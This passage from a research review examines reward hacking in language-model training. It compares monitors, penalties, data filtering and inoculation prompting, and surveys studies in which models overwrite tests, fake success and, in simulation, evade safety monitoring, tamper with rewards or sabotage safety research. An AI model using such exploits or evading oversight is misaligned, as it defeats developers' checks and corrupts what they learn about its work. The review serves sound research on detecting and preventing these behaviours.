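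The effects on Llama-3.2-3B were similar but smaller. Hacking reduced its solve rate from 6.8 to 1.9 percent, and the discount brought it back up to 5.1 percent. The discount raised the solve rate of Qwen3-4B, the model that Wong and colleagues used, from 11.5 to 20.1 percent, and that of Qwen3-8B from 14.0 to 24.5 percent. Hacking also damaged skills outside the training task. On HumanEval, a set of simpler programming problems, Phi-4-mini solved 57.3 percent after unmonitored training and 68.2 percent after clean training.

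The experiment also supports the link between hard tasks and cheating. On easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini never hacked successfully, although the weaker Llama model still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models started hacking sooner.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The researchers built their monitor before the model had learned to hack, using examples of cheating and honest work written by another model. When they used the monitor to guide training, hacking stayed near zero even after they doubled the length of the run, and the model passed more held-out tests honestly than it did after unguided training, which left the cheating in. The experiment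 doesn't show how far the model remained behind one trained without the loophole.

### How much checking each method needs

*Countdown-Code* compares methods that need different amounts of reliable labelling. The model receives a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, such as 57. It can edit both the puzzle and the program that checks its answer, so it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the check. The researchers can compare its answer with the original puzzle, so they know its true performance exactly.

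Six of the eight models the researchers tested didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But many developers first train a model to imitate answers from a stronger one. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the ones that passed the check. About 1.2 percent of the answers they kept, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After imitating the kept answers and then going through reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before, cheated on 96 percent of puzzles.

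The researchers then tried several remedies on that model. All of them brought cheating below 20 percent, but they had very different effects on honest performance.

Removing the cheated answers from the imitation data worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout the later training, and the model honestly solved about 78 percent of puzzles, more than with any other method. This requires an exact check of every answer in the data, but only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

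With penalties, honest performance recovered and kept improving throughout training, even though the largest penalty took away only three-quarters of the reward, so a cheated answer still earned more than a wrong one. The penalties also made the model less likely to cheat on other programming tests. On HumanEval, the share of passing answers that cheated fell from 38 to 15 percent as the penalty rose. A penalty requires a check on every attempt, but the check can take little compute. Every way of cheating in this task involves editing a file the model should have left alone, so a simple comparison of the files finds it.

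Inoculation prompting needs no labels, although the prompt in this experiment described the loophole. It almost eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the prompt, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. A likely reason is that the model cheated on nearly every attempt while it had permission, so it got little practice at arithmetic. In the December 2025 benchmark, the prompt that best prevented cheating also harmed performance the most, and results varied widely between runs. Anthropic has used the technique in production training for a different purpose, to stop cheating from leading to broader misbehaviour.

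Telling the model not to cheat was worse. A mild instruction left honest performance at about 40 percent, and a stern one reduced it to zero.

The comparison covers a single model and an unusually simple task. Developers of office software or research agents would have no exact check for filtering their data, and cheating in those settings may not leave a changed file. The ranking of methods is therefore useful mainly to developers who can verify answers easily.

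### Training with rubrics

Many tasks have no tests to run, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer. The loophole is then whatever the grader wrongly rewards, and developers can't close it by moving a file.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader to measure the damage from reward hacking. They added half a point to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a particular layout, a blessing or praise for itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time, on either instruction-following tasks or medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task.

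On a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the cleanly trained one 33.3. The three models that had learned to exploit a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3, and the one that learned to praise itself scored lowest. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Among the three models that exploited a bias, the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, the one that learned to add blessings scored 43.2, and the third scored 44.4.

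General tests didn't always show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5, so a customer relying on this test would choose the model that is almost 10 points worse at following instructions. The researchers suspect that the test's judge also rewards the self-praising model's habits.

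Planting a bias makes it easy to measure but may exaggerate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, instead studied graders with their existing weaknesses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with two different graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent.

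With the weaker grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the score kept improving and reached 0.316. The stronger grader is also much more expensive to run, which the researchers give as one reason why developers still use weak ones. A developer on a tight budget could save money by stopping the weaker run at step 200, but would need an independent way to notice the peak, because the training reward kept rising.

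A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. When strong judges compared answers without the rubric, they rated the untrained model's answers above even those of the model trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise. Fixing this would require rewriting the rubrics, because an even stronger grader would only apply the same rubrics more faithfully.

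### What small models and known loopholes can't show

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the loophole or at least knew about it, so they could measure cheating precisely. A real developer who knew about the loophole would usually just close it. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method. Monitors are most useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed, which Wong and colleagues expect to be more varied and harder to describe than the ones they studied.

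The loophole was also open on every training task in the coding experiments. If only a few percent of a developer's tasks can be hacked, ignoring the problem may lower performance by far less than the 14 points that Phi-4-mini lost. Prevention would still mean paying to run a monitor on every task, so it could look much less favourable, at least in performance per dollar.

Small models are also easy to monitor well, because far larger models are available to do it. The company that trains the world's most capable model has no far more capable model to use as a monitor, so it may be unable to use the remedy that worked best in the coding task.

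It is also unclear how the results change as models grow. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models with seven and eight billion parameters cheated heavily after imitating the contaminated data. A smaller Qwen model cheated on less than 20 percent of puzzles, but Llama-3.1-8B, which is as large as those two, hardly cheated at all. More capable models can solve more tasks honestly, which should make cheating less useful, but they can also find loopholes that a small model would miss. Each run in the study by Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 hours on a single high-end chip or the equivalent, and nobody has published a comparison with this many repeats on a frontier model.

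The last table compares the main methods. The baselines differ, so the rows can't be ranked against one another by their numbers alone.

| Method | Effect on hacking | Effect on true performance | Labels required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a weaker judge, coding (Wong and colleagues) | Most runs still hack | 12.7%, against about 12% untrained | A labelled sample to set the threshold |
| Penalty from a stronger judge, coding (Wong and colleagues) | Less than with the weaker judge | 19.4% | A labelled sample to set the threshold |
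| Easier puzzles, no monitor (Wong and colleagues) | 60% of runs hack, against 100% | About 4 points higher across runs with and without monitors | Reliable tests to measure difficulty |
| Improved probe with screening, medical (Wong and colleagues) | Down 22.4 points | Down 1.2 points from unmonitored | A labelled sample to set the threshold |
| Improved judge, medical (Wong and colleagues) | Down 23.2 points | No loss from unmonitored | A labelled sample to set the threshold |
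| Improved judge, biographies (Wong and colleagues) | Down 86.2 points | Accuracy 0.32, against 0.11 unmonitored and 0.49 clean | A labelled sample to set the threshold |
| Perfect labels, coding (December 2025 benchmark) | Almost eliminated | Equal to clean training or better | Every attempt |
| Shortcut discount, Phi-4-mini (Wu and Tang) | From 99.9% to 24.9% | 12.0%, against 1.2% undefended and 15.2% clean | None, only pairs of example sentences |
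| Filtered imitation data (*Countdown-Code*) | Near zero | About 78%, the best of the methods tried | An exact check of the data, once |
| Penalty for tampering (*Countdown-Code*) | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving | A tampering check on every attempt |
| Inoculation prompting (*Countdown-Code*) | Below 20% | Falls, then partly recovers | None, but the prompt describes the loophole |
| Stronger rubric grader (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Reduced but not eliminated | 0.316, against a peak of 0.293 with the weaker grader | None beyond the rubrics |

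## Controlled experiments: what models learn from cheated attempts

A model trained on a hacked episode might learn skills that help with honest work, get better at finding exploits, or just become more inclined to cheat. A developer who discards the episode loses useful training only in the first two cases.

### General skill

Some models get better at math even when their rewards are meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's math model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

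The same kind of training rarely helped other model families. It often had no effect on Meta's Llama 3 or on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish copies saved throughout its training.

Shao and colleagues think random rewards amplify habits that a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and random rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65 percent to more than 90 percent. If the habit helps with math, the score can rise even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

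They trace the amplification to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can raise or lower the probability of a word. With a limit of 20 percent, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a word that starts at 2 percent once it reaches 2.4 percent. A word that starts at 90 percent would reach the limit only at 108 percent, which is impossible, so the limit never restricts its rise. Clipping therefore favors common habits over rare ones.

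*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that random rewards may instead have helped the model recall answers it had already seen. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time and answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen could not complete any of the problems in a newer set. It had evidently seen much of MATH-500 before.

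To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to a prompt format. Qwen scored badly with its official chat format, and training largely restored the score it could already reach without that format.

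Memorised answers probably explain much of the Qwen result, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for the mechanism that makes it recall them. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. It argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems too. They took two saved copies of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from shortly after its developers began adding more carefully selected material. They trained both copies on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written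 by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what the two copies already knew.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. One run still improved from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems, though this training included none. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23 percent.

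However, that run was the best of 32, and a developer would need a reliable grader to tell which run had been lucky. The large spread between runs may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable improvement. The model is using ability it already had, whether memorised answers or dormant skill.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether rewarding wrong answers can create new ability. Shao and colleagues had reported large gains from training on supposedly incorrect answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of those answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

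With these removed, the model scored 8 to 10 percent below one trained on correct answers and no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but did up to 6.1 percent worse when each had several. Bad rewards had made the model more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

Occasional random grading mistakes do much less harm. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on simple Python problems and reversed the grades for some groups of attempts. With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, the model scored within a point of the run with no reversed grades, although the margin of error allows for a loss of almost three points. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. A judge with 30 billion parameters lowered the model's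 best score by about 3 points, and one with 4 billion lowered it by almost 20, though each result comes from a single run.

Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies between models. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points when the rewards on 40 percent of questions were wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent. In these experiments, the model learns from the attempts that the grader scored correctly, despite the others, and nothing in the results suggests that the wrongly rewarded attempts taught it anything.

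*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to measuring what those attempts contribute. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python problems. Some copies had to pass the original tests, about three per problem, which let many wrong programs through. The others had to pass an average of 105 tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but on new problems the copies trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. Zhang could rule out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence.

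Zhang also examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the stronger tests, and found that almost half were genuinely wrong. These looked like buggy attempts to solve the problem, not deliberate cheating. The model made the same mistakes before training, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps. Rewarding the wrong programs seems to have taught the model almost nothing, good or bad. For models this small, better tests would have given a developer a more accurate score but not a much more capable model.

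A model probably learns less of use from a deliberate hack than from a buggy program or a randomly rewarded answer. A buggy program is at least an attempt at the problem, and a random reward sometimes goes to a good solution. Code that overwrites run_tests() and returns does nothing to find a median. Rewarding it might strengthen the careful reading that came before the hack, but none of these experiments isolates that effect. In Wu and Tang's coding experiments, Phi-4-mini did worse on separate programming problems after learning to hack than after clean training, so any benefit was too small to offset the damage.

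### Skill at finding exploits

A model that practises cheating may at least get better at spotting weaknesses in software. EleutherAI, a research group that works mainly on open models, built a collection of coding problems to study this. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 types of exploit, each with a grader vulnerable to it. A secure grader then checks whether an accepted program really solves the problem. In each problem description, the researchers disguised a hint about the weakness as a specification, log or error message.

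The researchers trained models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded on about 35 percent of the new types. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the grader about 25 percent of the time and Qwen less than 5 percent. Both models' skill at finding exploits transferred to new types, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use it without being asked.

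Training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted, although a few successes appeared only after training.

EleutherAI later tracked GPT-OSS-20B through a similar training run. The share of attempts that exploited the grader rose from 0.03 percent near the start to 61 percent. At first, most exploits looked accidental. At one early point, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 35 of 56 successful exploits, compared with 32 of 192 later. The write-up is inconsistent about whether the model had trained on the exploit types used in the test, so the earlier experiment is better evidence of transfer.

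Both experiments trained the model to imitate finished exploits. In reinforcement learning, the model has to discover exploits itself. When EleutherAI used reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, hacking developed very slowly unless EleutherAI prompted the models to hack.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, had more success. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open model, on varied coding tasks that could be hacked, without describing the hacks. They had designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one anyway by replacing the program that runs commands with a fake that always reported success.

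Some of what the models learned carried over to unfamiliar tasks. In a test of whether it would take more processors than it was allowed, GPT-OSS found a different trick and did the long calculations before the timer started. But the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, even when a better one was easy to find. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the training had taught a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but much less of the persistence that a good security tester needs.

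In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied the skill behind reward hacking by measuring how well a model can judge whether code is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and reason about cases where the two differ. In coding tasks with exploitable tests, this skill developed before sustained hacking began, and it predicted how soon and how severely the model would hack. The skill remained when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, although, according to Zhang, hacking fell to 3 percent.

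Much of this is useful, since a code reviewer needs to notice when a program passes its tests but is still wrong, and a security researcher needs to find ways around a program's protections. Anthropic already has models look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests other models, so that engineers can patch those weaknesses. It also advises outside evaluators to have a model try to escape from a test environment, under close human supervision, before the real test begins, and to tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds.

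A developer can teach this skill without rewarding cheating by making the exploit the task. With paired graders like EleutherAI's, the developer could ask for a program that the weak grader accepts and the secure one rejects. The model would earn its reward only by finding a real fault, as instructed. Developers could use this method to recycle environments that fail an audit, although someone would first have to build the secure grader.

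Training on tasks that ask for exploits would also be a more efficient way to learn security skills. Once a model overwrites the tests in every attempt at a task, GRPO gets no further training signal from that task, whereas a task that asks for exploits can require a new one each time. None of these studies compares the two approaches, but they give little reason to keep accidental hacks just to build security skills.

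Training a model on tasks that openly ask it to find exploits is also risky, because the model might then use exploits in other tasks where nobody asked for them. EleutherAI's result with GPT-OSS makes this worry reasonable, although the training examples in that experiment were ordinary coding problems rather than requests to find a weakness.

### A disposition to cheat

Reward hacking could also change how a model behaves far beyond the original tasks. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, from August 2026, Anthropic tested this by training a model in the same class as Opus, one of its more capable product lines, on 80 real environments. Each environment had either produced reward hacking in an earlier training run or turned out to be hackable when Anthropic reviewed it.

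According to Anthropic, the model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harmful things to succeed. In simulated tests it broke out of its assigned workspace, attacked other computer systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Another language model simulated the results of its actions, so it did no real damage. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

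This is the most realistic experiment of its kind, because the model was large and the environments came from Anthropic's production training. However, Anthropic's summary leaves the details to a longer technical post. It gives no hacking rates, capability scores, or indication of whether the model became better or worse at honest work. It also doesn't mention a copy of the model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, which would help separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training to score highly.

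Anthropic also found that adding alignment training, which uses tasks designed to teach good behaviour, can substantially reduce both hacking and reward seeking. If this works reliably, a developer might leave some hackable environments in training and correct the damage later.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made the models misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Afterwards, the models did well in standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the original coding tasks.

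Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. A version of GPT-4o whose training data was 20 percent insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when it was told to format its answers as Python code. These models learned by imitation, and insecure code is not the same as a hacked test, but the finding suggests that passing standard tests is weak evidence that a repair worked.

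Anthropic had reported a link between hacking and broader misbehaviour earlier, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about a few coding hacks, through made-up documents or in the prompt, then trained them on vulnerable coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Preventing the hacking, varied safety training and inoculation prompting each stopped this.

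Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the result. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried it with OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS models at the UK government's AI Security Institute in March 2026. Most of the models learned to hack, but few became broadly misaligned. The strongest candidate for a replication was a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. It misbehaved in 65 percent of trials of a test in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own role, but its overall misalignment score was only 12.8 percent. A comparison model that could not hack had also become more prone to misbehaviour.

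Part of the difference may come from measurement. Golechha and colleagues found that some of the original grading counted confused answers or philosophical discussion as misaligned, so they used a stricter standard. They also saw models hack while writing reasoning that described an honest solution. This mismatch was more common when a stronger KL penalty kept the model near its starting point, and it could make misbehaviour harder to detect.

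Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broader misbehaviour, even though GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. Both of their models did become misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate bad behaviour instead. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the made-up documents partly explain the difference, because they may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character.

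*Shallow Beliefs* complicates that explanation. Its basic setup had no such documents, yet it reports that five copies of Llama-3.3-70B became clearly more misaligned after learning to hack. However, the prompt described the hacks, and the tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution could never earn the reward.

| Study | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Broader misbehaviour |
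|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's models | Documents or prompts | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, prompts or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | By discovering them in training | Essentially none |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts | Clear increase |

Hacking was easy to teach in all the replications, but the damage spread further in some than in others, and nobody has identified which differences in models or training explain this. All of the replications also used many more hackable tasks than a careful developer would leave in, so it is hard to say how much harm a few faulty environments would do among thousands of sound ones.

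A habit of reward hacking affects a developer's costs even when it doesn't lead to broad misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked more often on several tasks they had never trained on, so a faulty environment can harm a model's work on other tasks.

### Keeping hacked episodes under inoculation prompting

If hacked episodes teach little that a developer wants, the argument for keeping them depends on how much work it takes to find and remove them. Inoculation prompting avoids most of that work, along with the loss of honest episodes wrongly flagged as hacks.

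A rough comparison shows when inoculation might be better than monitoring. Suppose a monitor stops all cheating but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, the usual rate for Wong and colleagues, so those attempts are all it wastes. Suppose also that an inoculated model cheats on every task it can. Inoculation then wastes fewer episodes if less than 5 percent of tasks are hackable, and it needs no monitor. If 20 percent are hackable, it wastes four times as many episodes as monitoring does.

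The assumption that an inoculated model cheats at every opportunity is plausible, since the inoculated models in *Countdown-Code* cheated at almost every opportunity. In the replication by Golechha and colleagues, the model also learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked for hacking. Permission to hack can therefore turn an occasional hack into the model's normal response.

The evidence that inoculation prevents broader misbehaviour is encouraging but limited. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models learned to hack but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never hacked. This result, with a different model, supports Anthropic's finding, although each run lasted only 24 training steps.

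Golechha and colleagues, who are government researchers, couldn't confirm Anthropic's result. They tried six versions of the instructions on a small OLMo model, and the prompts that permitted hacking produced the most misbehaviour on two of the tests. When a reader asked about the conflict, they agreed that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite, strongly telling models never to hack while continuing to reward them for it. If breaking a moral rule makes a model see itself as bad, this should have made the damage worse. Hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and the models still showed no broader misalignment. The result is little help in judging inoculation, since there was no misalignment to prevent in the first place.

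The permission also seems to work only when it is in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether developers could instead teach a model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, using about 56,000 made-up documents. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

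Even when inoculation works in standard tests, some prompts can bring back the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt itself triggered misbehaviour, and so did innocent instructions with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when a model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features, so their worst results may overstate the problem there.

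*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes the same weakness in a variant that uses an invented word to mark situations where bad behaviour is appropriate. Every test prompt containing the word increased misbehaviour. Telling the model that it was not in such a situation often did not help, although results varied widely between runs.

This matters because inoculation prompts can resemble ordinary requests. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* begins "Your only goal is to pass the tests", which a programmer in a hurry might write. A developer who relies on inoculation would therefore have to test the finished model on many such prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help in choosing them. The prompts that most strongly revive the behaviour tend to produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's,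 and this similarity predicts revival better than similarity in wording does.

Recontextualisation, the version in which the developer adds the permission only just before the update, might leave the model more honest practice. In the simplified notation used earlier, the update becomes:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x′)

Here y is the model's answer to the ordinary prompt, and x′ is that prompt with the permission added. The model never sees the permission while it works, so the permission doesn't directly encourage it to cheat. But the update also reinforces honest solutions under x′, so the developer needs the programming skill, but not the cheating, to carry over to ordinary prompts. None of the reinforcement learning experiments described here tested this version, so its savings remain hypothetical.

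## Practitioners' accounts: what sound training tasks cost to build and check

Developers buy and build thousands of training tasks, usually without knowing which ones have loopholes, so preventing reward hacking includes paying people to look for them. Barber and Denain's interviews are the fullest public account of what people in this business charge, pay and worry about. They interviewed 18 people from environment startups, newer AI labs and frontier labs, nine on calls and nine in writing. They don't explain how they chose the interviewees. Most of the people they quote are founders of environment startups or researchers at newer labs, and they include little directly from the frontier labs, which are the biggest customers.

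### Prices and total spending

All but two of the prices below come from the interviews. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the price of a website copy. Mechanize, a startup that sells software engineering tasks, estimated the computing cost.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
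| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

One copy of a product can support hundreds of tasks. If 300 tasks share a $300,000 copy of Slack, the copy adds $1,000 to the price of each task.

If Mechanize is right, training on a task usually costs more than buying it. By its estimate, a developer who buys a task for $500 and spends $2,400 on computing to train on it wastes $2,900 if the task is broken. Mechanize benefits if its customers believe this, because it is an argument for paying more for better tasks. But even if computing costs only a quarter of the estimate, or $600, it still exceeds the task's $500 price.

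Two founders independently said that exclusive rights make a task four to five times as expensive. A developer would pay another $1,500 to $2,000 to keep a $500 task from rivals. None of the interviewees gave a similar markup for a task that resists reward hacking, so the interviews don't establish a market price for soundness.

The best-known figure for total spending, $1 billion or more, is a budget that Anthropic discussed, not money spent. Barber and Denain attribute it to a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, apparently Stephanie Palazzolo's article on how Anthropic and OpenAI were training AI "co-workers". In October 2025, the news site ForkLog instead reported a rumour that Anthropic might spend "up to" $1 billion. It also put OpenAI's plans at about $1 billion for 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but those sums include pay for human experts.

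Figures for 2026 are firmer but cover more than environments. Financial documents seen by The Information show that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that, or $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models. These figures cover all of Mercor's data work. In April, The Information reported that Fleet, a two-year-old startup that builds copies of office applications, had reached a valuation of $750 million.

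Environments are still cheap compared with computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A $1 billion environment budget would be about 5 percent of that.

### Why quality is hard to buy

The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. A researcher at a newer lab called it "the minimum". A founder said checking a grader for hacks takes "many many iterations". Resistance to hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to hack over the previous year.

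Founders said they could find experts to write tasks but had trouble supervising them. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks for them, and someone has to catch this. One founder said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks at the required quality.

Buyers as well as sellers say that quality is scarce, though sellers have a reason to say so because scarcity justifies high prices. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that vendors often "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they have an AI write it and barely check the result. The structure of the market also makes the complaint plausible. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment companies, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of these companies and makes vendors follow set technical frameworks because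 managing so many is a burden.

The most detailed complaint is *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, published in June 2026 by Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can learn the wrong behavior from a software bug. For example, if a simulated customer database returns old records when it is busy, a sales agent that acts sensibly on those records gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. If a customer support environment rewards closed tickets, the agent learns to click "resolve" whether or not it has helped the customer.

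According to Auriel W, faults like these can ruin a training run and force the developer to throw the environment away. Auriel W recommends that environments stop with an error rather than return doubtful data, and that developers repair any environment that fails in more than 5 percent of episodes. These are rules of thumb from experience, and Auriel W doesn't measure how much computing power such failures waste.

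In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) counted similar problems. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. They fixed failures that ended sessions early in 49 environment repositories, and wrong grades or broken tasks in 34. A developer can rerun a crashed session, but if the environment reports the crash as a score of zero, the model is trained as if it had really failed. Some behaviours cause more crashes than others, so these mistakes are systematic, and according to the theory, systematic mistakes are more harmful than random ones. For instance, a model that runs thorough tests might run out of memory more often and learn to test less.

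Will Brown works at Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments and discussed the hub in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. In September 2026, Brown described fast, high-volume outsourcing and said developers use flawed models to build and check the next round of tasks. Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly, while most of its competitors sell theirs under exclusive contracts, so Brown also has a commercial reason to criticise the usual arrangement.

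Some experimental evidence supports the worry about flawed models. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write new tests to block known exploits in coding tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference solution, the answer known to be correct, so adding them would have made the tasks reject good work. A second model then judged whether tests blocked the exploits. When Rajan ran the tests, 30 of the 61 approvals that could be checked were wrong. In one run, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but only one was.

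Models did much better when Rajan kept only tests that the reference solution passed and the wrong answer failed. In a later, larger audit, this method produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong answers. Developers can therefore delegate much of the repair work to models, as long as they run the tests instead of relying on another model's opinion.

### Checking one task

A typical coding task comes with instructions, a reference solution and hidden tests. The cheapest check is to confirm that the reference solution passes and an empty answer fails. Developers can automate this for tasks taken from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that started with 450,000 code changes and kept 21,336 tasks after this check and several other filters. But a task can pass even if its instructions don't match its tests.

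In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller process and report how many hours it took. They revised SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of coding agents with 731 tasks from real software projects. One task asks for code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led agents to use the name of its folder, "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample" because the reference solution removed the ".app" ending, a step the instructions didn't mention.

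The researchers looked for such faults in two ways. First, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. Second, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and another model read the failed attempts to judge whether the agent or the task had caused each failure. Running the agents exposed 39 faulty tasks that the comparison had missed.

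Engineers then decided whether each complaint was right. For the Mac task, they added a phrase saying to remove the ending. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to solve each repaired task from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests. No agent had solved the Mac task before the repair, but all five systems tested afterwards did.

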